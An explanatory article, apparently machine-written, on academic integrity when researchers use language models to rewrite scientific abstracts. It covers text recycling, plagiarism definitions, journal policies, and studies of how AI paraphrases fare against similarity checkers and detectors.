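# Academic integrity when researchers use language models to rewrite scientific abstracts

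## What it means for a language model to rewrite an abstract

An abstract is a summary at the start of a scientific paper, usually 150 to 300 words long, in which the researchers state what they did, found and concluded. A language model is a computer program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that produces text after being trained on very large amounts of it. AI rewriting is the use of a language model to reword an existing text, anywhere from light correction to full paraphrase. Many researchers now paste their abstracts into a language model and ask for a better version, and the practice is common enough to have changed the vocabulary of published papers.

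Much of the rewriting that language models do on abstracts is ordinary editing, but some of it is plagiarism, hides that a paper repeats older work, or changes what the paper claims. An author may type the same request in each case, so the request alone is little help in telling them apart.

### Why the wording of an abstract matters

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors publishes advice that many medical journals follow. In *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal*, the committee asks that an abstract give the study's background and purpose, basic procedures, main findings (with specific effect sizes if possible), principal conclusions and important limitations, without overinterpreting the findings. Because all of this has to fit in one paragraph, single words convey what the paper explains over whole pages.

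Editors take such care because the abstract is the only substantive part of an article that many databases index and many readers read. According to *The Principles of Biomedical Scientific Writing*, a 2020 guide, journal editors read the abstract first, and reviewers decide almost entirely from it whether to review a paper. Researchers who compile systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, screen large numbers of abstracts and fetch the full text only when the abstract looks relevant. *PRISMA for Abstracts*, a 2013 reporting guideline, notes that some people can read only the abstract because of paywalls, slow connections or papers in languages they don't know. It adds that some health agencies outside the English-speaking world publish reviews in their own language with only the abstract in English.

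Abstracts contained errors well before researchers used language models to rewrite them. In *Accuracy of Data in Abstracts of Published Research Articles* (1999), Pitkin, Branagan and Burmeister reported that in at least a quarter of revised manuscripts at one medical specialty journal, the abstract contained data they could not verify in the body of the paper. An error in an abstract is therefore not proof of AI use.

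Here is an invented sentence, from a study that nobody ran:

> In this observational study of 212 adults, daily beetroot juice was associated with systolic pressure about 4 mmHg lower at eight weeks, which may reflect higher nitrate intake.

Several words in the sentence limit what it claims. "Observational" means that the researchers assigned nobody to drink the juice. "Associated with" describes a link without claiming that the juice lowered anyone's blood pressure. "About" and "may" are hedges, words that limit how strongly an author makes a claim. Here "about" marks the 4 as approximate, and "may" marks the nitrate explanation as a guess. Removing these words would make the sentence read better but would also make its claims stronger.

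### How a model rewords a text

A language model in an ordinary chat window rewrites an abstract by generating a whole new text, one word at a time, whereas a copy editor changes some words and leaves the rest alone. At each step the model computes which words are likely to come next, given the original, the user's request and the output so far. Because it regenerates even the sentences that end up unchanged, nothing in the procedure guarantees that a number such as 212 will be copied correctly, though it usually is.

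Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models. When the model wrote rhyming verse, candidate rhyme words were active inside it before it began the line. When researchers asked it for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time, and the model answered in the language of the question. The method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts. Still, the findings suggest that these systems reword and translate easily because part of the computation represents something like meaning, which the model then puts into words. This may also be why a rewrite can be fluent but slightly inaccurate.

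### Polishing, translation, paraphrase and writing from scratch

Polishing is AI rewriting that changes only the grammar, word choice and flow of the author's own draft. Translation puts the author's text into another language. Paraphrasing restates the whole text in new words and sentence structures while trying to keep the meaning. Writing from scratch differs from all three because the author supplies only notes, results or a bare request, and the model composes the prose.

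Rewriting differs from composition because it starts from an existing text. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) bases its experiments on this difference. When a model rewrites an author's paragraph, the original determines the findings and interpretations, so a researcher can check the new version against it for additions, softening, retractions and omissions.

The STM Association's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), drawn up by a group with members from several large publishers, lists nine activities. Language refinement, translation of the author's own work, and drafting are separate activities on the list. Drafting includes using AI to "significantly expand on or rewrite text", so a heavy paraphrase of the author's own paragraph falls into the same class as a paragraph that the model generated from a prompt. The document sets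 no threshold for "significantly".

Correction and paraphrase are harder to separate in practice than as categories. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (Uluslu, Gales and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of 450 essays by learners of English, measuring how much each version differed, word by word, from a human expert's minimal correction. The uncorrected originals differed by 13.0%, and the output of a specialised tool for minimal correction differed by 9.7%. Asked to correct the grammar, GPT-4o-mini produced versions that differed by 26.3%, about twice as much as the originals. Asked to rewrite the text while preserving meaning and tone, it produced versions that differed by 54.2%.

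For example, one learner wrote that students search "the way how to learn english". With the grammar request, this became "searches for ways to learn English". With the paraphrase request, it became "seeks ways to improve their skills", which reads better but is vaguer about what the students want. The essays averaged 193 words, about the length of an abstract, but they surely had more errors than most researchers' drafts. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model that newer ones have long surpassed. The percentages are therefore no guide to what an author would see today, though the ordering is probably more durable.

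Whether a rewrite preserves meaning depends on how one measures it. Uluslu and colleagues used an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, on which 1 is a perfect match, and found high scores of 0.92 for the grammar request and 0.85 for the paraphrase. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), however, reports that models significantly altered the meaning of essays collected in 2021, even when asked only for grammar edits. Both results can hold, because a score averaged over a whole text will barely change when one "may" disappears, even though losing that word can turn an abstract's tentative claim into a definite one.

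*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) lists typical ways that language models alter scientific text when rewriting it: dropping the full names of abbreviations, changing notation, omitting numbers and method names, replacing "Here we" with other wording, and adding material that was not in the original. In one rewrite, the model added a closing clause about "shedding new light" on human migration.

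Authors seldom specify which kind of rewriting they want. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) surveyed colleagues and students about the prompts they use on their own writing. The answers included "Improve the following" and "Please polish the following text". Neither prompt limits how much the model may change, so an author who wants polishing may well get a paraphrase.

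### Who gains

Authors who write in a second language benefit most from this rewriting. Their results may be as good as anyone's, but they must report them in English. They once relied on a paid editor or a patient colleague for help, and a model now gives much of that help in seconds, at little or no cost.

The essay experiment suggests how much rewriting can hide a writer's native language. Uluslu and colleagues had a second model, GPT-4o, guess each writer's native language from nine candidates. It was right for 88.9% of the original essays, 64.9% after the grammar request and 28.7% after the paraphrase. A reviewer inclined to mark down foreign-sounding English would notice far less of it. Readers may like the result too. In a pilot by Miletić and Falk, 20 experts in computational linguistics rated AI-improved passages from papers in their field as more understandable and more exciting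 than the originals, although the same experts voiced negative attitudes towards language models. The pilot did not single out second-language authors, so it is stronger evidence for polishing in general than for polishing those authors' work in particular.

Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, has exposed dozens of papers with undeclared chatbot text, but he does not oppose such tools. He told Retraction Watch in 2023 that, as a non-native speaker, he sometimes uses the translation program DeepL and then corrects its mistakes. He thinks it is wrong for a researcher to let the tool supply something the researcher did not have in mind.

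### Whose text goes in

Cabanac's test applies to the model's output, but the input matters at least as much. Suppose a physiologist pastes the sentence from the invented beetroot study into a chatbot, types "rewrite this so it reads better" and puts the result in the abstract of a new paper.

When a researcher uses a language model to rewrite a sentence from her current draft, she is editing. Copy editors have long done the same for authors. The only open questions are whether the new sentence is still accurate and whether the journal expects her to disclose the tool.

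If the sentence comes from an abstract she published two years ago, this is text recycling, which means reusing her own earlier text in a new document without presenting it as a quotation. Many people call it self-plagiarism. If the new paper also presents the same 212 adults and the same 4 mmHg result as new, it is redundant publication, however it is worded.

If the sentence comes from another group's paper, she may be committing plagiarism by restating its findings without a citation in a place where readers expect her own results. Literature reviews also restate other people's findings in new words, but they cite the source.

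The chatbot's output could be identical in all three cases, so it would not show where the sentence came from. A real "current draft" may also contain a paragraph from an old paper or a sentence copied months earlier from someone else's paper, and polishing the draft does not change where those came from.

People broadly agree about taking someone else's words, but much less about reusing their own. Cary Moskovitz, who led a research project on text recycling at Duke University, said the biggest challenge is probably the lack of "visible and consistent norms" (*No clear guidelines on self-plagiarism in science, Moskovitz says*, Environmental Factor, 2020).

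### Plagiarism under the US rule

Definitions of plagiarism vary between universities and journals. For federally funded health research, Part 93 of Title 42 of the US Code of Federal Regulations provides a legal definition. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) revised Part 93 in 2024, and institutions must apply the new version to allegations they receive from 1 January 2026.

HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) defines plagiarism as taking "another person's ideas, processes, results, or words" without giving proper credit. This includes copying sentences and paragraphs verbatim or nearly verbatim, without attribution, in a way that materially misleads readers about the author's contribution. It excludes the limited use of near-identical phrases to describe a commonly used method, because there are few ways to describe a procedure such as taking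 someone's blood pressure.

The words "ideas" and "results" matter most for AI rewriting. The clause on near-verbatim copying may not cover a thoroughly paraphrased passage, but if another team found the 4 mmHg difference, the result is still theirs in any wording. An older working definition from HHS's Office of Research Integrity (ORI) also included ideas taken from a confidential grant application or a manuscript under review.

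HHS excludes self-plagiarism from its definition of research misconduct, along with disputes over authorship or credit, including those between former collaborators. When commenters on the draft rule asked for more clarity about self-plagiarism, HHS replied that the phrase "another person's" in the definition already covers it. A researcher who reuses her own abstract therefore does not commit research misconduct under this definition.

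A researcher whose conduct falls outside the federal definition of research misconduct may still be in trouble. Part 93, as it stands in the eCFR (the government's online edition of the regulations), leaves institutions free to deal with such conduct. Journals also have their own rules, and ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* holds humans responsible for any AI-assisted text they submit.

A matching passage alone is not enough for a federal finding of research misconduct. The conduct must depart significantly from the accepted practices of the research community, and the evidence must make the allegation more likely true than not. The person must also have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Recklessness means indifference to a known risk, and honest error does not count as misconduct.

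HHS defines falsification to include changing or omitting results so that the research record no longer represents the research accurately, and it names abstracts among its examples of research records. If a model changes "was associated with" to "lowered" and the author does not correct it, the error is closer to falsification than to plagiarism, but it counts as falsification only if the author was at least reckless.

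### Similarity checks and AI-text detectors

Editors have two kinds of software for suspicious manuscripts that are easy to confuse. A similarity check looks for strings of words that a manuscript shares with earlier texts, and an editor can open any matches and read them next to the manuscript. An AI-text detector is a classifier that uses patterns in the writing to estimate whether a language model produced or reworded a text. It doesn't provide an earlier document for comparison.

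*Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) used 343,461 articles that scientists had posted online before ChatGPT appeared. The researchers had GPT-3.5-Turbo revise the abstracts under various instructions, each time preserving the core meaning. They then trained 48 classifiers, each specific to a field and a prompt, to tell the human versions from the revised ones. Since each pair had the same content, the classifiers could learn mostly differences in style.

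One of the two tools can therefore flag an abstract that the other does not. If an author copies another group's abstract by hand, a similarity check will probably find the match, but a detector should not flag the text as model-written. If the author has a model paraphrase that abstract first, the matching strings may disappear and the detector's score may rise. An author who only used a model to polish an honest draft can get the same high score.

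Many detectors cannot distinguish text that a model polished from text that it composed. *SnapJudge* (2026) describes this problem in detectors whose only verdicts are "human" and "AI", and its researchers trained a version with a third verdict, "AI-polished". They used about 114,000 human-written passages, about as many AI-generated ones and some 71,000 human passages that a model had rewritten for fluency and clarity. A verdict of "AI-polished" is more useful to an editor than "AI", but even when it is correct, the editor still has to find out whose passage the model polished.

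## Rewriting your own earlier abstract

The passage a researcher polishes with a language model often comes from their own earlier paper. Research advances in small steps, so a group that tests a vaccine in adults, then in children, then at several doses has to describe the same disease and vaccine each time. According to the American Society for Microbiology's *The Dos and Don'ts of Text Recycling* (2022), researchers who examined 400 papers in science and engineering found about three recycled sentences per paper, and only 15% of research groups recycled text on a significant scale.

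The US definition of research misconduct leaves out self-plagiarism, so the decision about how much reuse to accept falls mostly to journals and universities. They usually accept some, under rules written for copied and pasted text. With a language model, an author can reuse the whole content of an old abstract while rewording every sentence.

### What counts as text recycling

Much of the recent guidance borrows its definition from Cary Moskovitz's project at Duke, the Text Recycling Research Project, which began in 2017 with a grant from the US National Science Foundation. Hall, Moskovitz and Pemberton (2021), in *Understanding Text Recycling*, set out three conditions, all of which must hold:

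1. The material in the new document is identical to the material in the old one, or "substantively equivalent in both form and content".
2. The new document does not present the material as a quotation.
3. The two documents have at least one author in common.

The definition is neutral, so text that meets all three conditions may be perfectly acceptable. Adding a citation doesn't stop it from being recycled text. The third condition requires only one shared author. In *A Model Text Recycling Policy for Publishers* (2022), Moskovitz, Hall and Pemberton compared pairs of papers from the same federal grant and found that fewer than 7% had identical author lists. A researcher's earlier abstract therefore usually belongs to other people as well.

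The project classifies reuse mainly by where the text comes from. In developmental recycling, an author reuses material from unpublished documents she produced during her research, such as a talk, a poster, a grant proposal or an ethics application. This is usually acceptable. In generative recycling, she reuses parts of a published document in a new work that makes a clearly distinct contribution. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much she reuses, what kind of material it is, and whether she is open about it with editors and readers.

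The project uses the term "adaptive publication" when an author republishes the core of a paper openly and with permission for a different readership, for instance in translation. It uses "duplicate publication" (also known as redundant publication) when she offers the same content to the same readers as new work.

### What COPE and the model policy allow

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises journal editors, and its text recycling guidelines began as a draft by editors at the publisher BioMed Central. They asked other editors for comment in 2013, and opinion was split. In the discussion that COPE (2013) posted, one commenter complained that authors with doctorates ought to know how to reword. Another replied that nobody can steal from himself, and that as an editor he had encouraged authors to describe identical methods in identical words.

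The finished version, BioMed Central's *Text recycling guidelines*, treats each section of a research article differently. Some overlap may be unavoidable in the introduction and can even be useful in the methods. A little may be acceptable in the discussion. Recycled conclusions are unlikely to be acceptable, and recycled results that duplicate published data almost never are, unless the author has a good reason to repeat the data, such as extending an earlier study, and openly discloses the repetition.

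The guidelines have no entry for abstracts. Since an abstract condenses every section of the paper, it is sensible to judge each sentence by the rule for the section it summarises. A researcher can probably reuse an opening sentence about why high blood pressure matters, but cannot reuse the sentence that reports the main result as if the finding were new.

An editor who finds minor overlap in a manuscript may do nothing or ask the author to rewrite the overlapping passages and cite the earlier article. More significant overlap can lead to rejection. If the overlap includes data, the editor should follow COPE's procedure for redundant publication instead.

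The main requirements of the project's model policy for publishers are that authors tell the editor about recycled material when they submit and seek permission, when practical, from anyone who is an author on the old document but not on the new one. The editor can then advise on whether the reuse is appropriate and how to tell readers. In a talk that COPE's *Text recycling* (2024) summarises, Moskovitz recommended a short separate statement at the end of the paper, before the references.

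Moskovitz and his co-authors deliberately set no word counts or percentages. A percentage would be a poor guide for abstracts anyway, because a recycled 200-word abstract is only 4% of a 5,000-word paper but may be the only part many people read.

### A conference abstract that becomes a journal abstract

This is the easiest case. ICMJE's *Overlapping Publications* lets a journal consider a complete report of a study after the researchers have presented an abstract or poster at a scientific meeting. The project classes such reuse as developmental recycling. In his COPE talk, Moskovitz said one reason it is acceptable is that the material has not been in the public domain. That reason fits a poster better than an abstract that the society has put online, and Hall and colleagues allow for exceptions when the source is widely available.

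Journals differ on what the author must cite. The American Society for Microbiology permits reuse from conference abstracts with appropriate citation. In *Text recycling*, a July 2026 editorial in *Conservation Physiology*, O'Boyle, Rodgers and colleagues accept reuse of conference material and suggest a reference in either the acknowledgements or the reference list. The reference takes one line, so there is little reason to leave it out.

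In computer science, however, a paper in conference proceedings often has the status of a journal article, and Hall and colleagues treat reusing one wholesale in a journal as duplicate publication. An author in that field has to check what the conference published and whether the journal version adds enough to it.

### Two papers from one dataset

Suppose the physiologist from the invented beetroot study has published her blood pressure result and is now writing a second paper, about sleep in the same 212 adults. ICMJE accepts more than one paper from a dataset if each adds substantially to the others and later papers cite the earlier ones. When a new manuscript is closely related to a published paper, the author should say so in the submission letter and enclose a copy of the published paper. If the data come from a clinical trial, the author must also identify the later paper's analyses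 as secondary and give the same trial registration number.

The researcher can reuse her earlier description of the participants in the new abstract. She probably should, since identical wording shows readers that these are the same people. The sleep result needs new text because it is new. If she also mentions the 4 mmHg difference, she has to mark it as old with a phrase such as "we previously reported", since abstracts rarely include references.

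Presenting the blood pressure result again as new would be redundant publication, which concerns the ICMJE mainly because it can lead to double counting. A researcher gathering studies on beetroot juice could mistake the two papers for separate studies and count 212 adults as 424.

### A thesis summary

Most editors accept text from an original thesis. O'Boyle and colleagues want the thesis named in the reference list or the acknowledgements. In *How to publish articles from a PhD thesis*, the French Committee for Open Science (Ouvrir la science) also wants the author to mention the thesis in the submission letter. The committee cites COPE's position that depositing a thesis in a university repository does not count as publishing it.

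Similarity-checking software doesn't make that distinction, however, and will match an article to a thesis in an open repository as readily as to a journal paper. Pourret (2026), in *Text recycling and dissertation overlap in the era of open access*, argues that many early-career researchers now have legitimate manuscripts rejected for this reason, and proposes that submission systems ask authors about overlap in advance. A doctoral student in this position has an obvious motive to have a chatbot reword her abstract before she submits it, although she has done nothing wrong.

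Some theses are collections of articles the student has already published. An abstract taken from such a thesis may be a published journal abstract, in which case the rules for published text apply.

### A grant summary

Grant proposals count as unpublished working documents, so reusing a grant summary in an abstract is developmental recycling. In a guide for the US Office of Research Integrity, the psychologist Miguel Roig also accepts reuse from internal grant applications and similar documents, with the approval of anyone who co-wrote the original and, where applicable, the institution. Authors don't normally need to cite an unpublished proposal. If the funder has posted the summary online, mentioning this to the editor is safer.

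When an author has a model turn a grant summary into an abstract, the content is a bigger worry than the etiquette. A grant summary describes what researchers intended to do, so the author needs to check that the abstract doesn't present planned sample sizes or hoped-for results as facts.

The rule is stricter when an author reuses text from a published abstract in a new grant proposal than when she does the reverse. Hall and colleagues say she should clearly indicate the recycled text and give its source.

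### Rewording until the similarity check passes

Before submitting her second paper, the physiologist runs a similarity check, which matches four sentences of the new abstract to her old one. She asks a chatbot to reword them, then reruns the check, repeating both steps until nothing matches. This improves the similarity score but has no other clear benefit.

Researchers were rewriting their own earlier text to remove overlap before chatbots existed. In *Common Misconceptions about Text Recycling in Scientific Writing* (2022), Moskovitz, Hall and Pemberton describe how companies sold publishers software that flags overlapping text, then sold the same tool to universities so that researchers could find and change the overlap before submitting.

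A researcher who uses a language model to rewrite her own earlier abstract may no longer be recycling text under the project's definition. That definition covers material equivalent in both form and content, and Moskovitz and his co-authors extend it to text disguised by superficial changes. This includes swapped synonyms and rearranged clauses. A language model can go much further and change the structure, order and emphasis of every sentence. The content stays the same, but the form arguably doesn't, and the definition doesn't specify how different the form must be to fall outside it.

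But escaping the definition helps her very little. If her four sentences present the old blood pressure result as new, the paper is redundant publication whether or not she rewords them. ICMJE defines duplicate publication by substantial overlap with an earlier paper "without clear, visible reference" to it, and doesn't require shared wording. Hall and colleagues consider resubmitting the same essential content with superficial changes meant to deceive just as unethical as resubmitting the paper unchanged. A thorough paraphrase with the same purpose is surely no better, and may be worse in practice, because it removes the matching sentences that would have led an editor to the earlier paper.

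If the four sentences were harmless, such as a line of background and a description of the participants, they didn't need rewording, and changing them can confuse readers. When "daily beetroot juice" in the first abstract becomes "regular intake of a nitrate-rich vegetable drink" in the second, a reader who knows the first paper will wonder whether the researchers changed the drink.

*Text recycling and self-plagiarism in research* (2024), the University of Melbourne's guidance for its researchers, allows them to paraphrase their own published text only if they cite the original.

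Editors are partly responsible for the confusion. In interviews and surveys, the project's researchers found that editors who were unsure about copyright sometimes told authors to reword recycled passages. O'Boyle and colleagues write that authors will usually have to rewrite affected sections, and must also add citations and clarify what is new. An author who uses a model to comply with such a request isn't hiding the reuse from the editor, but her readers will learn of it only if she also adds the citation.

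### Do readers want new words?

In *Legalize text recycling*, Moskovitz, Hansen and Yelverton (2023) make the project's case against rewording for its own sake. They argue that arbitrary changes make it harder to see how one study differs from its predecessors, and that the new version may be less clear than the old. They also ask why scientists should spend time thinking up synonyms so that software won't flag text that is fundamentally the same. This work is hardest for scientists whose main language isn't English.

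Language models have weakened the second half of that argument, since rewording now takes seconds. The first half still holds, and it probably matters more now that rewording is so easy.

Roig is the best-known critic of the project's position. He starts from what he calls the reader-writer contract, the implicit understanding that a text is new unless its author indicates otherwise. In *Comment on Cary Moskovitz' "Text Recycling in Health Sciences Literature"* (2017), he accepts reusing text without telling the reader mainly for phrases, and only in very complex descriptions whose technical terms have no good substitute. He thinks anything longer needs quotation marks or some other signal. He also thinks rewording helps readers, and cites memory research in which people understood and recalled ideas better after encountering them in a good paraphrase.

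Other editors also expect new text. Pesquisa FAPESP's *The echo of ancient words* reports that an editorial in *Nature Human Behaviour* defended reusing text in methods sections but called reuse elsewhere "far less desirable or justified". The editors added that researchers who keep writing the same paragraph should ask whether any of their papers need it, which is good advice for the first sentence of many abstracts. Only a minority of editors seem to reject all recycling, though. Three of 21 editors the project interviewed said they tolerated none.

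None of this justifies rewording an abstract to beat the software. Roig agrees that nobody should rewrite old prose merely to make it look different and avoid a charge of self-plagiarism. He wants authors to rewrite because they can now explain their work better. A model could help with that, and an author who thinks the new version is clearer has a reason to use it. But Roig's contract concerns what readers believe about the text, and a reworded old result misleads them at least as much as a copied one. The memory research doesn't justify disguising an old result either, because a paraphrase can help people recall an idea while leaving them unaware that the finding is old.

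The two camps differ little in practice, since both would accept a recycled passage with a plain statement of where it came from. Roig even accepts a long verbatim stretch of methods if the author introduces it as a reproduction of her earlier text. In most of the cases above, disclosing the reuse in one sentence to the editor and one to the reader does more good than repeatedly rewriting the passage with a chatbot.

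### Copyright

Copyright is a smaller obstacle than many authors fear. In written answers that COPE published after a 2020 webinar, members of the project said they could not imagine a case where recycling the abstract of one's own journal article would fall outside fair use, the US exception for limited copying. Laws elsewhere vary, and an author may have signed away some rights in the publishing contract. Rewording offers little protection here too, because the law treats a version that stays "substantially similar" to the original as the same text. Moskovitz, Hansen and Yelverton knew of no lawsuit over text recycled from one research article to another.

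### What journals ask in 2025 and 2026

In the *Conservation Physiology* editorial, O'Boyle and colleagues say that their journal's software often finds recycled text in submissions and that awareness of COPE's guidance seems poor. They accept limited amounts of previously published text in introductions and discussions, but none in results or conclusions. They advise authors not to write over old manuscripts, and to use the cover letter to disclose overlap and explain what is new. The journal may reject a paper without a chance to resubmit if it recycles text extensively across several sections or if there are doubts about whether its findings are new.

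There is nothing about AI in the editorial, the project's guide for researchers, its article on the model policy or Melbourne's statement. No major body seems to have issued a rule specifically for authors who use a language model to reword their own published text.

ICMJE's guidance comes closest to covering the use of a language model to rewrite your own earlier abstract. The January 2026 revision added a section on AI, and ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* makes humans responsible for citing appropriate sources and obtaining permissions when they use these tools. Those sources presumably include an author's own earlier paper. ICMJE's list of changes for January 2026 does not include the rules on overlapping publications.

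*AI, plagiarism and text recycling* (Ekanger, 2025) describes a workshop planned for a conference in Hamburg in October 2025. Participants would draft flowcharts, checklists and answers to common questions for journals to give their authors. The plan was to explain AI use alongside plagiarism and text recycling, which editors know better, although Ekanger notes that authors and editors still misunderstand both.

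## Rewriting someone else's abstract

A researcher who rewords another group's abstract without giving credit commits plagiarism under the US rule, which covers ideas and results as well as words.

*How Large Language Models are Transforming Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2022) uses a definition of plagiarism that also includes structure. The sentence from the invented beetroot study shows why such definitions cover more than words. The hard part was recruiting 212 adults and measuring their blood pressure, and scientists get credit for that work. Someone who paraphrases the sentence still takes the result of that work, even though the wording is different.

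Heavy rewording of a copied passage used to be fair evidence of intent, because it took time to do by hand. It is much weaker evidence now, because a researcher who asks a model to improve a whole draft may inadvertently disguise a copied sentence she had forgotten was there.

### Where a summary ends

"An earlier study linked daily beetroot juice to slightly lower blood pressure" is a proper paraphrase when followed by a reference. Abstracts rarely include references, so the words "an earlier study" are usually the only attribution there.

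Citing an abstract doesn't fully settle whether rewriting it is acceptable, though. *Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) examines a logistics paper whose related-work section seems to be a string of other papers' abstracts, each run through rewriting or translation software. The logistics paper cited the originals, which gave their authors some credit. But one rewritten abstract, about classifying Turkish tweets, followed the original almost sentence by sentence and kept all five of its accuracy figures. In another, "CNN", short for a type of neural network, had become "Cable News Network".

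A summary picks out what matters for the new paper, so someone has to read the original paper and decide what matters. An author can use a model to help with this, provided she checks the result against the original paper and cites it. There is probably no sharp line between a close summary and a cited copy in new words, but a passage that keeps every point of someone else's abstract in the original order is a copy.

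### Counting five-word runs

Similarity checkers such as Turnitin and iThenticate rely mainly on matching strings of words, according to *Semantic Reconstruction of Adversarial Plagiarism* (Maiti, Panth and Satapathy, 2025). A simplified version of this method counts the runs of, say, five consecutive words that two texts share. Commercial products have their own rules.

The beetroot sentence has 28 words and therefore 24 five-word runs, starting with "In this observational study of" and "this observational study of 212". Here is the count for a copy and for a paraphrase:

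| Version | Text | Runs shared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | In this observational study of 212 adults, daily beetroot juice was associated with systolic pressure about 4 mmHg lower at eight weeks, which may reflect higher nitrate intake. | 24 of 24 |
| Paraphrase | Among 212 adults in an observational study, those who drank beetroot juice every day had systolic readings roughly 4 mmHg lower after eight weeks, possibly because they consumed more nitrate. | 0 of 24 |

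The paraphrase shares at most three consecutive words with the original ("4 mmHg lower"). It keeps the study design, the number of people, the size of the difference and the tentative explanation.

Changing a single word does much less. If the plagiarist replaces "daily" with "regular", only the five runs that contain the word disappear, and 19 remain. But if he replaces every fourth word, no run of five words remains, though three-quarters of the sentence is unchanged. This is why crude software could get past similarity checks long before ChatGPT.

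### Tortured phrases

Early rewriting programs replaced words with synonyms regardless of context, which works badly on technical terms. Cabanac and his co-authors called the results "tortured phrases". "Artificial intelligence" became "counterfeit consciousness", "signal to noise" became "flag to clamor" and "random forest", a statistical method, became "irregular timberland". They could reproduce the tortured phrases by entering the correct terms into Spinbot, a free rewriting website.

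"Tortured phrases" describes a May 2021 search of a large database of papers for 30 odd rewordings of standard technical terms. The Elsevier journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had the most matches. The paper estimates that the journal had accepted around 500 questionable articles, though this estimate is based mainly on how quickly the journal accepted them. The rewriting sometimes changed the reference list too, leaving citations to works that don't exist.

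Cabanac explains in *Problematic Paper Screener* that these phrases typically come from tools people use to get stolen text past plagiarism software. They give an editor good reason to look for a source, but they don't prove theft, since a bad translation of an author's own text can also produce them.

Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues report in *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector* that the list of known tortured phrases has grown to more than 7,000, and that the screening tool searches about 130 million articles for them. They tested a new version of the search on papers from the publisher Hindawi, focusing on 2020 to 2022, the years with the most flagged articles. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, so the timing of this peak fits a switch to better tools, although it may only reflect the history of one publisher. In either case, a list of known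 phrases is little use for detecting text from a program that doesn't produce them.

### Paraphrases by language models

Shortly before ChatGPT came out, Wahle and colleagues had two language models, T5 and GPT-3, paraphrase passages from arXiv (an online archive of research papers), student theses and Wikipedia. They kept the paraphrases that stayed close to the original in meaning but shared few of its words.

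The study had 105 participants. Fifty of them judged whether passages were original or machine-paraphrased, without seeing the two versions side by side. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. They averaged 82% on the output of SpinnerChief, a paid word-swapping program, but only 56% on T5's paraphrases and 53% on GPT-3's. The other 55 rated writing quality. On a five-point scale for clarity, they gave GPT-3's paraphrases 3.92, compared with 3.98 for the originals and 2.52 for SpinnerChief's versions.

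Software did only a little better. The best detector was GPT-3, with an F1 score of up to 66%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The F1 score combines the share of paraphrases that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. PlagScan, a commercial plagiarism checker, did no better than guessing on GPT-3's paraphrases, but its test was a bit strict because the researchers counted a hit only when more than half of the text matched.

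Paraphrasing with an early chatbot did not guarantee that a text would pass a similarity check. In *The Ability of ChatGPT in Paraphrasing Texts and Reducing Plagiarism*, Hassanipour, Nayak and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, produce 90 paraphrases of three passages from one of their own medical papers. The passages were 319 to 1,148 words long. When they checked the paraphrases with iThenticate, an average of 45% of the text still matched, with 48% matching after one round of paraphrasing and 42% after a second. They took 25% as the most that a journal would accept, so the typical paraphrase failed. Results did not differ significantly among the five prompts they tried.

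Murdock and Tadinada (2025), in *Can AI Tools Reliably and Effectively Detect Plagiarism in Scientific Writing?*, got nearly the opposite result with chatbots of the same generation. In 2023 they put together paragraphs from published dental research papers and ran them through SmallSEO, a free plagiarism checker. It flagged every copied paragraph. After ChatGPT and Google's Bard rewrote the paragraphs, it missed 87 of 90.

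Their way of counting can't explain the gap, because they counted a whole paragraph as caught if the checker flagged any part of it. The free checker was probably worse than iThenticate at finding the original wording that remained, though the texts and the requests differed too. So a claim that AI rewriting "beats plagiarism checkers" means little unless the reader knows which checker and model were used.

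Murdock and Tadinada also asked the chatbots to spot the copied text. ChatGPT found none in 15 trials. Bard flagged about a quarter of the paragraphs and often gave a wrong or invented source. Today's models are far better, but an editor should still open and read any source a model names.

### Hundreds of papers on the same associations

The experiments so far used text that researchers had copied on purpose. In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) looked for repetition in the published literature and then tested whether rewritten papers would pass a check.

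The researchers chose papers that used NHANES, the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, whose data anyone can download. Many of these papers have the same form, testing whether an exposure, such as a vitamin level or a diet score, is associated with a disease. The researchers called papers redundant if the papers tested the same exposure against the same outcome in the same national population.

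The search went like this:

1. They searched PubMed, an index of medical research, for papers from January 2021 to July 2025 that named NHANES in the title or abstract. This gave 15,597 papers. They then removed 1,657 that referred to a separate Korean survey and 50 comments on other papers.
2. They drew up lists of 217 exposures and 162 outcomes, and matched them against the titles. This left 3,465 papers.
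3. They read the titles and abstracts, and kept papers that tested the same pair with only small variations, such as different survey years or slightly different age limits. They excluded studies of special groups, such as cancer survivors.

The result was 411 redundant papers in 112 journals, covering 156 pairs of exposure and outcome. Five journals published 44% of them. The link between chronic kidney disease and the "oxidative balance score", a measure of diet and lifestyle, appeared in six papers within a year. In 67 cases, the repeat appeared in the same journal as the earlier paper.

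There were 3 redundant papers in 2021, 12 in 2022 and 198 in 2024. Wider use of NHANES can't fully explain the rise of about seventeenfold from 2022 to 2024. The number of papers using NHANES doubled over that period, from 2,535 to 5,182, which should at most roughly quadruple accidental overlaps if researchers picked their topics at random.

In the second part of the study, three of the researchers used GPT and Gemini models to turn papers from the set into three "new" manuscripts with altered figures. Each took about two hours, including correcting the models' mistakes. iThenticate gave the manuscripts overall similarity scores of 26%, 19% and 14%, excluding reference lists. No single source accounted for more than 5% of any manuscript, and the publisher Springer Nature advises that matches of 1% to 5% with one source are generally not a sign of plagiarism.

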